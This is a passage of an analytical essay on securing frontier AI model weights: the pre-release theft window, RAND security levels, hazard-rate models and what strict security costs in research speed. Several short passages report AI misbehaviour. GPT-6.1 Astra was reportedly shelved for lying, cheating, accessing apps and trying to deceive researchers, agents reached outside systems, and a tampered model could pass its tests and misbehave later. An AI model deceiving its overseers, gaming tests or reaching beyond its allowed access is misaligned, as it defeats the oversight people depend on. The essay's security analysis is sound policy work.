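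A hired team testing for a few weeks can do far less than a thousand specialists working for years. The tests also would not measure the risk of bribery or blackmail unless the developer tested its staff, which has legal and ethical limits. For the strongest states, a developer will have to rely on judgement, and it would do better to plan for a range of rates, perhaps 1% to 15% a month, than for a single rate. Comparisons between defences are more reliable than the rates themselves. For example, a two-month fixed delay cuts the thief's expected share by about half or more at every rate in that range.

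## Protecting models before release

A stolen model is most valuable to a rival in the first months after the developer finishes it, and the public usually can't use it for much of that time. During the pre-deployment window, the time between completion and release, only a few people and machines need to hold the weights, so the developer can protect them best when they are most valuable.

### Why unreleased models are worth more

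A stolen model loses its value to a rival quickly, so a thief who waits for its release often misses the period when it is most valuable. Once the model is on sale, rivals also have the cheaper option of distilling it. Before then, they can only steal it or match it with their own research. A thief with the weights can also distil the model better than a customer can, because the thief sees the full reasoning and nobody blocks its questions. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article, warns that Chinese developers could use stolen unreleased models to train smaller, cheaper ones, as DeepSeek has done with its own R1. Smaller models need fewer chips, so a thief's shortage of chips protects the owner less than it might seem to.

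The developer may also be using the model to build its successors. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which is more capable than Claude Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). The company had no plan to release it but used it heavily for coding and other work (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). On Anthropic's test of how well its models can substitute for its researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview (thezvi, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). These scores don't convert into research speed, but a thief with Model 2 would probably have had a better research assistant than any model Anthropic sold.

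A model's unpublished results can be worth stealing too. In December 2026 the NSA called for immediate encryption upgrades after AI companies privately reported previously unknown weaknesses in current systems, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The NSA warned that an adversary who stole the findings, or reached them independently, could in theory decrypt a great deal of sensitive Western data, according to UDN's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*. Officials said the advances were not an "immediate and widespread threat", and the models involved may already be on sale. But findings like these might fit on a few pages, so a traffic limit that protects terabytes of weights would not prevent their theft.

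### From the training run to the first customers

The period before release when a model is worth stealing has no sharp beginning. During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. A checkpoint from the last days of training is nearly as good as the finished model, so a thief who already has access to the developer's systems doesn't have to wait for training to finish. At this stage, the people who can reach the weights are the engineers running the training and the staff who manage the storage and the data centre.

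Next, the developer trains the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. This produces many versions, including some that don't refuse, and each one the developer keeps is another file worth stealing. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release.

Staff start using a model before its release. According to the system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave staff an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour alignment assessment. Staff could use the model through an interface without touching the files, but the servers behind it needed copies of the weights. When thousands of people and their coding agents use a model all day, it may run on many machines before release.

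Outside testers get access at about the same time, and some need the model without its safeguards to find out what it can do, which makes a leak at this stage especially dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models, running without cyber safeguards, reached the internet because someone had misconfigured a third party's test environment. None of these incidents was a theft, but they show that an environment a developer believes is closed may be open.

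A restricted release gives more outsiders access to a model. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to about 40 technology companies. In April, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using the model without permission. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. It told TechCrunch that it had found no evidence of an effect on its own systems, according to Developments Today's *Anthropic investigates reported access to Mythos*. Even Bloomberg's account describes people using the model, not copying its weights. The confirmed facts are a reason to limit the number of outside environments with access to a model, but they are not evidence that anyone has stolen a restricted model.

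A general release finally puts the weights on servers in many data centres, some of which belong to cloud companies.

### How long the window has been

Companies rarely announce when they finish a model, so most of these windows from 2026 are minimums.

| Model | Existed by | First release outside | Time in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February (early version in internal use) | April, to about 40 companies | Five to eight weeks |
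| Anthropic's Model 2 | 15 July | None planned | At least 30 days by mid-August |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August (OpenAI warned of its possible cyber abilities) | 3 September, to selected customers | At least 27 days |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | September (OpenAI announced a result from it) | None by 6 October | Unknown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September (OpenAI shelved it) | None | No end date |

The public can wait much longer for access than the first outsiders. Most people had no access to a model of Mythos Preview's class until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, 15 weeks after staff began using the early Mythos Preview. Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model. ChinaTalk's estimate that American companies hold models about two months longer than Chinese ones is plausible given these cases, but there are too few of them to confirm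 it.

The time between finishing a model and releasing it may be getting longer. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that the White House reacted to Mythos with what amounts to an involuntary licensing or preapproval system for frontier models. Any weeks officials spend on approval would add to the delay. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a model can help build its successors would give companies another reason to leave finished models unused.

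GPT-6.1 Astra shows that the period before release can also last indefinitely. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that OpenAI had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Cancelling a release doesn't delete the weights, and a thief who took them would also get the behaviour that made OpenAI cancel it, including attempts to deceive researchers. The thief might also have fewer safeguards against that behaviour.

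### Longer holds and larger prizes

ChinaTalk argues that holding finished models back for longer delays whatever rivals learn from released models. The American companies keep improving their models in the meantime, so their lead, counting unreleased models, should at least hold steady and might grow. But the longer hold also makes the weights more valuable to steal, because rivals go longer without any other access to the model.

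Some recent evidence supports the first effect. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 but fell behind, partly because of better defences against distillation, according to a person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. This is one anonymous account of one delay, and new American limits on rented chips may have contributed to it. Still, it suggests that rivals slow down when they lose access to the outputs of American models.

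The earlier formulas can show when each effect is larger. The triangle that measures the benefit of an immediate theft, rL²/2, is also the owner's whole advantage over the rival from a model that nobody steals. Subtracting what a thief can expect to gain at a hazard rate of h leaves the advantage that the owner can expect to keep:

r[L/h − (1 − e^(−hL))/h²].

The next table uses a seven-month lead and a hold that is three months longer than before. If rivals depend entirely on released models, the lead grows by the full three months, to ten. If they depend only a little on released models, the lead might grow by one month.

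| Advantage the owner keeps (point-months) | Theft rate 7% a month | 15% a month | 30% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra hold (seven-month lead) | 24 | 21 | 16 |
| Extra hold, rivals learn a little from releases (eight months) | 31 | 26 | 19 |
| Extra hold, rivals depend on releases (ten months) | 47 | 37 | 27 |

If the hold doesn't change the theft rate, it helps in every column. It does harm only if the more valuable target attracts a much stronger attack. Suppose the rate starts at 7% and a state responds to the hold by sending its best specialists. If rivals depend on releases, the owner is still better off until the rate reaches about 34%. If rivals learn only a little from releases, that threshold is about 18%. If they learn nothing, any increase in the rate leaves the owner worse off.

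ChinaTalk thinks that Chinese companies gain more than six months from following closely, which favours holding models back. But Anthropic and OpenAI now claim to block most distillation. If that is true, holding a model back longer denies rivals less than it used to, because they learn less from it once customers have access. A company that blocks distillation well has less reason to hold models back, and vice versa.

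None of this applies to a thief with lasting access, who gets every model s months after completion whatever the release date.

A hold might also lower the theft rate, since an unreleased model can stay on far fewer machines than one that serves millions of people. That depends on how the developer uses the model during the hold. Model 2 had no customers, but heavy use by staff may have required many servers.

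### Strict protection for a short time

Concentrating security on the window makes sense because early thefts bring the most benefit. Suppose the theft rate is normally 15% a month and a developer can cut it to 3%, but only for two months. Cutting it in the first two months lowers the thief's expected share of the benefit from 27% to 14%, about the same reduction as halving the rate for all seven months. Cutting it in the last two months lowers the share by less than half a percentage point.

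Several measures suit a short window better than they would suit a model in public use.

**Small access lists.** Before release, nobody in sales or customer support needs the model, and few researchers need the weights. Access lists should also cover information about the model, since a thief has to know what exists and where it is. At OpenAI, anyone who could access the company's code could also see the technical details behind many projects, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. In October 2026, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to look up which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. The case is unproven, but it suggests that an internal tool able to search every document may give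 employees information the access lists are meant to keep from them.

Storing the weights in fewer places reduces the risk of theft. If each place adds 1% a month to the theft rate (an invented figure), the chance of theft over two months is 18% with ten places and 4% with two. The developer can delete old checkpoints and unused versions, though it needs at least one backup. The gain is smaller if all the copies depend on the same login system.

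**Isolated storage.** A developer can take a shelved model off its network, since no customer is waiting for it. A model still in testing can run on a separate cluster with few connections. Isolation also makes sabotage harder. The Cipher Brief warns that an intruder could tamper with a model during training so that it passes its tests but misbehaves later. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI cut off its most capable systems' internet access before it resumed training them in the autumn. OpenAI did this after its own agents had reached outside systems, but limits on what can leave a cluster also hinder theft.

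**Tight traffic limits.** Suppose 5,000 employees each receive 200,000 tokens a day from a new model (these figures are also invented). That is about four gigabytes of text a day in total, so a thief who could use all of this traffic would need 250 days to send out one terabyte. Customers of a popular model receive far more text. If coding agents produced a hundred times as much text for the staff, the thief would need two and a half days, unless the agents' work stayed inside the protected network.

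After release, the developer can relax some of this protection and copy the weights to more data centres. A patient thief could get inside during the strict period and wait for protection to loosen. Strict protection still helps against a rival, who loses about half of the benefit by waiting if the strict period lasts two months. Someone who wants the model for an attack loses much less by waiting. A developer should therefore keep strict protection on a dangerous model until the same ability is available elsewhere or defenders have had time to prepare, whatever the release date.

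Each model needs this protection only temporarily, but new models arrive quickly. OpenAI has typically beaten its own record in about two months, with gaps ranging from one month to several. A company at that pace nearly always has at least one unreleased model worth stealing, so in practice it needs a permanent strict environment that each model passes through.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have an environment that would stop a strong state. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put both companies at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify this, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. But Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or states using advanced methods, according to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable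 to Chinese and other government hackers*. The company added that it didn't believe any leading developer had reached that standard.

### The case for government help

The Cipher Brief argues that companies alone can't protect unreleased models from states, because they lack the government's intelligence and legal powers. It warns that hackers who target these models could know more about the most advanced American AI than American national security officials do, and that those officials might first learn of a powerful model after it is stolen.

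The article makes four main proposals:

- Agencies should work with developers to understand their internal models, including those the companies never intend to release.
- Intelligence agencies should look for foreign operations against AI developers and share what they find quickly, with classified briefings where necessary.
- CISA, the NSA and the FBI should publish voluntary guidelines for protecting internal models and keep them up to date, as American health authorities do for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.
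- The president should designate AI and advanced computing as critical infrastructure, with one agency in charge of helping the sector. The companies should also have a centre for sharing information about threats.

The second proposal is best suited to protecting a model for a short period. A company warned that a foreign team has started targeting its suppliers can tighten access before the next training run ends. Without the warning, it might find out from its own logs months later, after the model's most valuable period. Intelligence agencies can also see an attacker's preparations in places where a company has no right to look.

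A shared threat centre could make attacks more expensive. If one developer discovers an attacker using a zero-day and tells the others the same day, the attacker can no longer use it against any of them. This works only if companies tell their competitors about embarrassing break-ins, even shortly before a stock market listing. Guidelines and a lead agency would probably help more slowly, because they can raise the general standard of protection but don't provide current information about who is attacking a company.

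Telling the government about unreleased models is risky because more people would know which models exist and what they can do, and foreign hackers have broken into American agencies before. Officials don't need the weights to understand a model's abilities, so companies could brief only a few people and leave out where the files are stored.

By late 2026, companies were telling the government about at least some of what their models could do, as the encryption reports show. The government seems to share less with them. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied the companies' security, said in December that they still needed access to classified threat assessments and specialised expertise, according to Gupta. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought that voluntary effort was not enough and that the companies "should frankly be required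 to do a lot more". The Cipher Brief's guidelines would have been voluntary for models in the United States. A government that makes companies wait for approval before release has a stronger reason to require better protection, because its review lengthens the period when theft is most valuable.

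## Keeping weaker attackers out

Protections at or just below SL3, where security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026, probably wouldn't stop a strong state, but they may stop most others who want a frontier model, including criminals, terrorists and competitors. Stopping smaller states is harder and usually requires SL4.

### From SL2 to SL4

RAND's levels differ more in what the defender assumes about the attacker than in the number of security measures. The table lists some of the measures RAND adds at each level.

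| | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | Only on servers, encrypted | On dedicated devices under central control | In isolated storage, with a limit on output built into the hardware |
| How staff reach them | With a physical security key | Through software that makes copying hard, often with several people's approval | Through specialised hardware |
| Dishonest staff | Not considered | An insider-threat programme | Occasional integrity tests, and vetting of investors |
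| Testing | Outside reviews | A well-funded elite team that sees the design and code | Testers with experience of intelligence agencies, who try to steal the weights |

SL2 mostly means applying good industry practice everywhere. An insider, such as an engineer with a grudge, may be able to steal the weights without any hacking. RAND leaves insiders out of the threat model at this level and calls them one of the biggest remaining risks.

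At SL3 the defender has to assume that the attacker already has some unexpected access or ability. RAND groups insiders with criminal gangs because defending against each costs about the same, and the SL3 list includes all the measures needed against either. The measures also overlap. A hacker who has taken over an honest employee's laptop looks like an insider, so an interface that stops employees from copying the weights stops the hacker too. RAND advises drastically reducing the number of ways in and monitoring every supplier, including the air conditioning provider.

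SL4 is the level for keeping out smaller states, since it should stop most standard operations by intelligence agencies. RAND lists 38 ways of attacking a developer, eight of which are probably infeasible for criminals and insiders but feasible for leading state agencies. At SL4 the defender therefore stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. Because the scale ranks operations rather than countries, SL4 also blocks much of what a major state does routinely.

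RAND made these judgements in 2024 and warned that feasibility could change. If AI tools now find zero-days cheaply, some criminal groups can probably do things that only states could do in 2024. A developer that completed the 2024 list for SL3 may no longer stop all the attackers SL3 was meant to stop.

### Fewer thieves, fewer owners

Keeping weaker attackers out lowers the chance that anyone steals the weights, because the hazard rates of independent attackers add up. It lowers the danger even more, because the excluded groups include those most likely to misuse a model.

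Suppose that two top states each have a 3% chance per month of stealing the weights, ten smaller states have a 1% chance each, and forty criminal or terrorist groups have a 0.25% chance each. Suppose also that a theft leads to a catastrophe, through malice or carelessness, in 1% of cases for top states, 3% for smaller states and 10% for the other groups. These figures are invented.

| Who can still steal the weights | Theft rate per month | Chance of theft within 7 months | Rate of thefts that end in catastrophe |
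|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 26% | 84% | 1.36% a month |
| States only (SL3) | 16% | 67% | 0.36% a month |
| The two top states only (SL4) | 6% | 34% | 0.06% a month |

In this example, SL3 cuts the theft rate by less than 40% but the rate of catastrophic thefts by almost 75%. A developer that judged its security only by whether anyone could steal the weights would miss most of the benefit.

Carelessness would matter even if every thief had the same motives. If each holder of a model has an independent 2% chance of a disastrous accident, the chance of at least one such accident is about 4% with two holders and 55% with forty.

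The conclusion depends on the 10%, which is the least certain number in the example. Most criminals want money, and most terrorist groups have never come close to a weapon of mass destruction. If the risk were 1% for every attacker, SL3 would reduce the danger only by the same proportion as it reduced thefts.

### Whom the rules name

Developers' security policies and the main European rules differ in whether they name attackers. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does, but it excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers that specifically target the company. The planned ASL-3 controls that Anthropic described in 2024 resemble RAND's SL3 list. They include temporary access to the weights that requires a colleague's approval, and fake weights as bait for intruders.

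Version 3.4 of the company's policy, in force since 8 July 2026, keeps those protections and ties further recommendations to what a model can do:

- **Known chemical and biological weapons.** If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make them, Anthropic promises at least ASL-3 protections. It thinks every developer should be able to show that theft wouldn't make individuals and small teams much more dangerous.
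- **New chemical and biological weapons.** If a model could replace scarce world-class specialists, the company recommends security roughly at SL4 for the whole industry. Its own promise is still ASL-3 or better, applied to more uses.
- **Automated research.** If a model could do the work of large, top-tier research teams, the recommendation is again roughly SL4. The attackers now include teams backed by the strongest states, and insiders up to the chief executive.

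For automated research, Anthropic recommends SL4, which on RAND's scale isn't meant to stop a top-priority operation by a leading state. SL4 therefore doesn't cover every attacker the recommendation lists. Anthropic also says that developers under a credible common safety regime need not treat one another as threats, which would shorten the list.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the rewritten policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He approves of naming SL4 but finds it surprising that Anthropic isn't trying hard to meet the standard it recommends to others. The company's answer is that a developer that held back alone could leave the least careful ones in the lead. That is a better argument about pausing than about security. Stronger protection for one company's weights reduces the danger from those weights whatever its competitors do, although it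 does cost the company speed.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it.

| Rule | Attackers | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Named indirectly, through RAND's levels | SL2 for models that help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 or SL4 for models that greatly speed up AI research |
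| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | No fixed class that the controls must defeat | Layered defences, restricted access and outside audits for models with "High" capability |
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | Outside non-state attackers, insiders and any others the company expects | A goal that each company sets for itself |

DeepMind's lower figure is the weakest point in the table. RAND's SL2 does not guarantee protection against insiders, so a company could meet the recommendation for a model that helps build weapons and still lose the model to one employee. The levels are minimums, and DeepMind's real security may be higher.

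The EU Code is the broadest of the three on non-state attackers, because signatories can't leave out insiders. It doesn't explicitly require them to include foreign intelligence services, though a company with a frontier model would struggle to argue that it doesn't expect attacks from them. An outsider can't learn from any of these rules how long the protection should hold.

### The non-proliferation argument

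*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest case for treating weaker attackers as a separate problem. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. The paper divides policy towards dangerous AI into deterrence, non-proliferation and competitiveness.

Deterrence works only on opponents who can be found and have something to lose. It should restrain rival states, because a state that seems about to gain a decisive advantage through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. A terrorist group may have no territory to threaten, so the remaining option is to keep it from getting what it needs for an attack, as governments do with fissile material and the ingredients of chemical weapons. For AI, it would need advanced chips and model weights. The strategy also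 adds safeguards to stop people from misusing models they can legitimately access.

Rival powers can also agree on keeping weaker attackers out more easily than on who should lead. The United States and the Soviet Union competed in building nuclear weapons and still cooperated to stop others from getting them. Washington and Beijing have a similar reason to keep a model that can design pathogens away from terrorists, whichever of them built it.

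By this argument, SL3 and SL4 are worthwhile even to someone who is sure that China will steal American models. They may also be better than SL5, because sabotage as a deterrent depends on each side knowing roughly how far the other has got, and a project that rivals cannot spy on might alarm them more than one they can.

Weights are harder to contain than uranium, though. A bomb-maker needs kilograms of material that is very expensive to produce and sets off radiation detectors, while copying a model takes only disk space. Nuclear controls have remained useful despite small failures, such as the loss of a little material, but a thief needs only one complete copy of the weights. The argument therefore supports security more strongly as a way to delay the spread of a particular capability than as a permanent barrier.

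### Khanna's two kinds of theft

Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, made a similar distinction in letters dated 30 September 2026 to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* reports his view that a hostile non-state group with an advanced model could endanger all of humanity, while a Chinese theft could wipe out the American lead with a single click.

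He asked each company for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access its weights, and to describe its defences against them. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters. Anthropic had in effect answered part of the question in its August risk report.

In April, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks had already written to nine companies to ask whether they could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models, how they managed insider threats and whether they would tell the government about an attack (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). At a House hearing that month, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute testified that the country could not safeguard its weights "if the CCP decides to steal them" (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses*).

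Mahmood may be right about China, but his answer doesn't settle Khanna's worry about non-state groups. A company could fail against China and still hold off every criminal gang, so a single overall security level wouldn't show Khanna whether it can keep out non-state groups. A count of known attempts would help less, because a company that looks harder for them will report more than a careless one.

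### When the thief loses or shares its copy

A state that steals the weights has to protect them too, and states sometimes fail to protect their secrets. RAND lists several American intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools developed by the NSA. A month later the WannaCry attack used one of them and reached 200,000 computers in 150 countries. The United States blames the attack on North Korea, a much weaker cyber power.

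The danger can be estimated in two steps. If states steal the weights at a rate of a per month and a stolen copy then leaks at a rate of b, the chance that weaker groups have it by month t is

1 − (a·e^(−bt) − b·e^(−at))/(a − b).

In the earlier example, only the two top states can still steal the weights, so a is 6%. The last row shows the chance if the forty weaker groups could steal the model themselves, at a combined rate of 10% a month.

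| How weaker groups get the weights | Within 7 months | Within 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| A state's copy leaks, at 1% a month | 1% | 10% |
| A state's copy leaks, at 5% a month | 6% | 38% |
| They steal it themselves | 50% | 91% |

Stolen weights may leak from strong attackers to weaker ones. This weakens the case for keeping weaker attackers out, but most of the case remains, especially in the early months. The leak rate is uncertain. Weights are too large to leak as easily as the NSA's tools did, and a spy agency that keeps one copy on an isolated machine might hold it for years. But a government that wants its companies and laboratories to use the model has to make many copies, and the people holding them may be no better at security than the original owner.

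A state could also share the model on purpose. It has reasons not to, since every new holder could use the model against it or reveal the theft. But Abdul Qadeer Khan, who took European centrifuge designs to Pakistan in the 1970s, later ran a network that sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

A thief could share a stolen model more subtly by letting a company train an open-weight model on its outputs. The thief would not have to give away the original, and the new model might look like ordinary research. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes in a joint report on Chinese AI that releasing open-weight models is a deliberate strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent. Security against criminals would not stop them from getting the new model, though it would be weaker than the stolen one and they would get it later.

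### When anyone can download a rival

Open-weight models match the frontier after some months, so criminals may only have to wait. RAND accepts this argument for any single model, since securing copies makes no sense once the developer has published the weights. The same is true once someone else publishes an equally capable model. Khawam (2026) adds in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model when they publish it, which leaves governments to look for other chokepoints.

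Keeping weaker attackers out delays their access to a frontier model's abilities until open models catch up. Open models have recently trailed the frontier by about four to six months, and developers often hold a finished model for a month or two before release. A gang that stole a model on the day it was finished would therefore have its abilities about five to eight months before it could download an equally capable open model. That is long enough for defenders to fix most flaws in software that updates quickly, but not those in equipment that owners seldom update.

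The EU Code follows this logic. It exempts a model from the security commitment if a more capable model can be downloaded. Otherwise, the company must protect the weights until it publishes or securely deletes them. It is hard to decide when an open model has caught up, because it can match a stolen model on a general index and still be months behind at cyberattacks. The exemption should therefore depend on the dangerous ability rather than the average score.

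The lag could also change. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory safety tests for both open and closed models because guardrails on open ones are hard to apply and nobody can monitor their use, Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*. Dozens of technology companies have urged Washington not to restrict open models. Amodei also opposes a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, Hindustan Times reports in *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*.

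Chinese developers may also publish less for commercial reasons, since the House Homeland Security Committee believes they have begun to make money from their free models. If developers stopped publishing the best open models, weaker attackers could no longer wait for one to match today's closed models, and keeping them away from the closed models would delay them by years instead of months. The longer delay would also leave more time for a state's stolen copy to leak.

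## What strict security costs the developer

Security slows research when it makes staff wait for access, approvals or data. A slower developer loses some of the lead that its security is meant to protect, so a measure can prevent a theft and still leave the developer worse off.

### How security slows research

Restricting access to the weights means fewer people can work directly on the model. Dean assumed that around 1,000 employees at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic handled weights in their daily research in late 2024. Many could work through an interface instead, but engineers who train a model and researchers who study its internal workings need the weights themselves.

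*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from the SL5 Task Force, is the most detailed public plan for strict security. It keeps the weights of the most sensitive models in "weight enclaves", isolated clusters that each occupy a single site. Every program must pass tests and be cryptographically signed before it runs there, and nobody may write code interactively inside. An engineer who normally changes a line and reruns the program a dozen times a day would have to do most of that work elsewhere, without the real weights.

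The enclaves are part of a larger network with no outside connection. Data from outside waits in a separate staging area while software screens it for content designed to corrupt a model, and people review what the software flags. Any transfer that exceeds an enclave's outbound bandwidth limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several distant data centres. In that case the developer would lose computing power as well as staff time.

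Compartmented research means telling each team only what it needs to know. Brundage points out that fewer people then look at each problem. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that the extreme version common in American government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs". In Dean's scenario, the number of staff with access to the most sensitive research falls to between 100 and 300, but only when AI is doing much of the research.

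Thiergart considers the government clearance process too slow for the industry. Clearances also exclude many essential staff, since both she and Brundage note that many are not American citizens. The draft standard replaces clearances with five levels of private vetting, from basic checks to verified interviews with the employee and her references. Only people at the top level may enter the most protected rooms without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private vetting can be good enough without government help.

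Some staff would rather leave than work under strict security. The protected rooms have no wireless devices and, where safety codes allow, no windows. Thiergart says hardly any frontier engineers want to move to the desert to work beside a data centre. Employees who resign take ideas with them, so overly strict rules can cause leaks as well as prevent them.

### How large the slowdown might be

There seem to be no public measurements of how much security slows AI research. The available estimates are mostly judgements about SL4 and SL5. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* argues that no company is likely to reach SL5 if it has to do so within four years, particularly without "a crippling tax on productivity". In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025), METR's policy director, reports that companies increasingly ask METR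 whether the proposed levels are commercially viable. Someone told him that a company with 30 employees might have to halt its research and move everyone to security.

Since Anthropic managed ASL-3 alone at what it called a reasonable cost, the cost probably rises steeply somewhere above SL3.

The total slowdown depends on how much of the work the rules affect. If a fraction f of research work takes k times as long as before, and the rest is unchanged, research slows by

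1 − 1/(1 − f + fk).

| Share of work under strict rules | Slowdown if that work takes 50% longer | Slowdown if it takes twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 17% |
| 50% | 20% | 33% |
| 100% | 33% | 50% |

The formula assumes that staff time limits the pace of research. If experiments already wait in a queue for chips, an extra day for approval may not slow the research. A developer could replace these guesses with measurements by timing similar projects inside and outside a restricted environment.

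### Why a company can't do it alone

Brundage calls a 50% slowdown "simply untenable" for a company acting alone. At half speed, a company would lose a three-month lead in six months to a competitor moving at the company's original speed. With a 10% slowdown, losing that lead would take two and a half years.

He thinks most individual measures cost far less than 50%, though introducing all of them at once would be very disruptive. Companies therefore add security gradually, as they think they can afford it. In 2025 he expected this to be too slow to stop sophisticated states from stealing the extremely powerful systems he saw coming.

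If the careful company falls behind, a less careful competitor will have the best model, and a state can steal that one instead. The careful company will have given up its lead without protecting the country's lead.

### When security pays for itself

A simple test compares the lead that security can be expected to save with the lead that it uses up. Security is worth its cost if

(p₀ − p₁)(L − L′) > dT.

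Here p₀ is the chance of theft without the extra security, p₁ is the chance with it, L is the lead if no theft happens, L′ is the lead after a theft, d is the slowdown, and T is the number of months the slowdown lasts.

Suppose that strict security slows research by 10% for 12 months, which shortens the developer's lead by 1.2 months. A theft would cut the lead from seven months to two, a loss of five. If the security lowers the chance of theft from 50% to 20%, it reduces the expected loss from theft by 0.3 × 5, or 1.5 months. The net gain is 0.3 months, about nine days. Each of the other rows changes one of these assumptions.

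| Change to the example | Lead saved (months) | Lead used up (months) | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.2 | +0.3 |
| The slowdown is 5% | 1.5 | 0.6 | +0.9 |
| The slowdown is 20% | 1.5 | 2.4 | −0.9 |
| The slowdown is 50% | 1.5 | 6.0 | −4.5 |
| The lead is five months | 0.9 | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| The lead is nine months | 2.1 | 1.2 | +0.9 |
| The chance of theft falls only to 40% | 0.5 | 1.2 | −0.7 |
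| The chance of theft falls to 10% | 2.0 | 1.2 | +0.8 |

With the other values held fixed, the net effect on the developer's lead changes sign at a slowdown of 12.5%, at a lead of six months, or at a 24-percentage-point fall in the chance of theft. A fall from 50% to 26% has the same effect as one from 90% to 66%. A 50% slowdown would reduce the lead overall even if it prevented a theft that was otherwise certain, because it would use up six months of lead to save five.

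A security measure that is worthwhile for one year may not be worthwhile for two. If the theft rate stays constant, a 50% chance of theft in one year becomes 75% over two, and a 20% chance becomes 36%. Over two years, strict security saves about two months of lead but uses up 2.4 months.

The example may overstate how much the slowdown hurts the owner, because it assumes that the owner loses 1.2 months of its lead whether or not a theft happens. But a thief who gets every model two months after completion keeps the owner's lead at two months however fast the owner works. The slowdown then shortens the lead only if there is no theft, and the net gain rises from 0.3 months to about 0.5. A rival that learns from the owner's releases would also slow down somewhat when the owner does.

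The test covers only the race with a rival state. Protection against criminals and terrorists is an extra benefit, and it can justify a measure that loses slightly more lead than it saves. Because the probabilities are guesses, a gain of 0.3 months is too small to base a decision on. The test is more useful for ruling out measures that slow everybody down but barely hinder a thief, and for identifying measures that hinder a thief but barely slow anyone else, such as a limit on outgoing traffic that most researchers never notice.

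### Protecting less, more strictly

Brundage's plan to protect the weights but not every idea would also reduce the slowdown. In the earlier table, strict rules that make work take 50% longer slow research by 33% if they cover all of it, but by 9% if they cover a fifth. Over a year, the developer would lose four months of lead under the broad rules and 1.1 months under the narrow ones. Narrower protection helps the developer less if stolen ideas would help a rival nearly as much as the weights.

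He would also let companies adjust the "security vs. convenience" knob for each model. The SL5 draft similarly reserves its enclaves for models that pass a capability threshold set by the company. Outside the enclaves, but still on the isolated network, AI systems can write and run experiments on confined machines without full human review of the code.

The draft is mainly for a company close to automating AI research. Such a company would earn more of its money from its own discoveries and less from selling access, so isolation would cost it less than it would cost a company with millions of customers. In 2025 Thiergart did not know whether a developer could keep running models for customers at SL5.

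### Sharing the cost

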